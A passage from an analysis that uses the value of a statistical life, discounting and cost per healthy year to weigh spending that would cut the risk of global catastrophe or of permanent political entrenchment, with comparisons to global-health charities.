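Shulman and Thornley start from what people will pay for their own safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation uses a range that starts at $7 million, with a main figure of $11.8 million.

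They then apply it to their $400 billion of measures:

1. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people gives each American at least a 5/9 chance of dying.
2. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

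About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share alone, worth $517 billion, exceeds the cost. The benefits are over 20 times the cost with a 0.5-point cut in risk, the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate. The argument holds even if Ord's 10% is wrong, as long as the measures lower the risk by the stated amount.

It leaves out catastrophes that kill few people. A price for political freedom would fill that gap. Americans valued free elections at 0.81 log units of income a year, and the same experiment implies an average income of about $72,000. For a small change in probability, the most a person would pay and the least they would accept are nearly equal, and both are proportional to 0.81 × $72,000, or about $58,000 a year. With a 7% discount rate and the usual death rate, permanent loss of elections costs the average American about $610,000.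 That is 9% of the $7 million value of a life, which happens to equal scenario B's share of universal death.

Lowering the probability of permanent entrenchment in the United States by 0.1 percentage points in ten years' time would therefore be worth about $100 billion today. If the $400 billion of measures also achieved this, their total benefit would rise from $646 billion to about $750 billion. The addition matters more for measures that only prevent entrenchment, because their estimated benefit would otherwise be almost zero. A $10 billion programme would be worth its cost if it lowered the probability by 0.01 percentage points.

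This price may be too high. American agencies estimate the value of a life mainly from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, whereas the price of elections comes from hypothetical choices. A government that used both would be giving survey answers about freedom the same weight as actual choices about safety.

Shulman and Thornley also want governments to count what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, such as protecting future generations. At $5 each, Americans could fund $1.65 billion of such work a year. Governments could count concern for freedom abroad in the same way. As a precedent, the US Department of Justice has counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. But when citizens say in surveys what they would pay for their own freedom, their answers may already include concern for each other's, so analysts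 should check before adding the two.

It is much easier for a programme to pass a government's cost-benefit test than to match the cost-effectiveness of malaria nets. A government that spends up to $7 million to save one of its citizens is paying well over a thousand times what GiveWell's top charities spend to save a child. A programme can therefore be good value for American taxpayers but a poor choice for a donor who values everyone equally. The government doing the analysis may also be the one seeking to entrench itself, in which case it would have little interest in the result.

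### Stating probability and tractability separately

The safest way to present a comparison is to report three numbers separately: the loss if entrenchment happens, the probability that it happens, and how much a given amount of money would change that probability.

Cost per healthy year = spending / (cut in probability × loss if entrenchment happens)

This formula doesn't include the probability of entrenchment. The probability matters only if someone states the reduction in risk in relative terms, such as 1% of the present risk, and then it has to be an explicit factor in the calculation. Calling entrenchment "less important" because it is unlikely, and then multiplying by a low probability, would count the same doubt twice.

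The next table shows how far $1 billion would have to lower the probability to meet Coefficient Giving's bar of $100 per healthy year. The last column gives the cost per healthy year if $3 billion lowered the probability by 0.1 percentage points, as in the 2022 calculation. All rows use today's life expectancy.

| Outcome prevented | Loss, billion DALYs | Cut that $1 billion must buy, percentage points | Cost per healthy year at the 2022 rate |
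|---|---|---|---|
| A worldwide, felt wellbeing only | 2.8 | 0.4 | $1,100 |
| A worldwide, stated price | 23 | 0.04 | $130 |
| B worldwide, felt wellbeing, income and early deaths | 18 | 0.06 | $170 |
| B worldwide, stated price, income and early deaths | 51 | 0.02 | $60 |
| B in one democracy of 343 million people | 1.2 | 0.8 | $2,400 |
| C worldwide, permanent terror | 149 | 0.007 | $20 |
| Universal death | 328 | 0.003 | $9 |

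Readers can now disagree about tractability without reopening the question of what freedom is worth. If $1 billion could lower the chance of worldwide entrenchment by 0.1 percentage points, spending it that way would be better than global health in every worldwide row except the first. The nets would be better if the money achieved only a hundredth of that, unless it also prevented mass killing on a scale close to extinction. In that case, the spending would beat the nets but still fall short of the bar.

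When the size of the cut in probability is uncertain, the analyst should average the possible cuts, not the possible costs. Suppose $3 billion is equally likely to lower the probability of scenario B by 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 points (illustrative figures). The average cut is 0.037 points, which gives about $460 per healthy year. Averaging the three costs would give about $6,300, because the case where the money achieves almost nothing would dominate. The average cut should also include the chance of doing harm. Adding a fourth, equally likely case in which the programme raises the probability by 0.1 points would shrink the average cut to about 0.003 points and raise the cost to more than $6,000 per healthy year.
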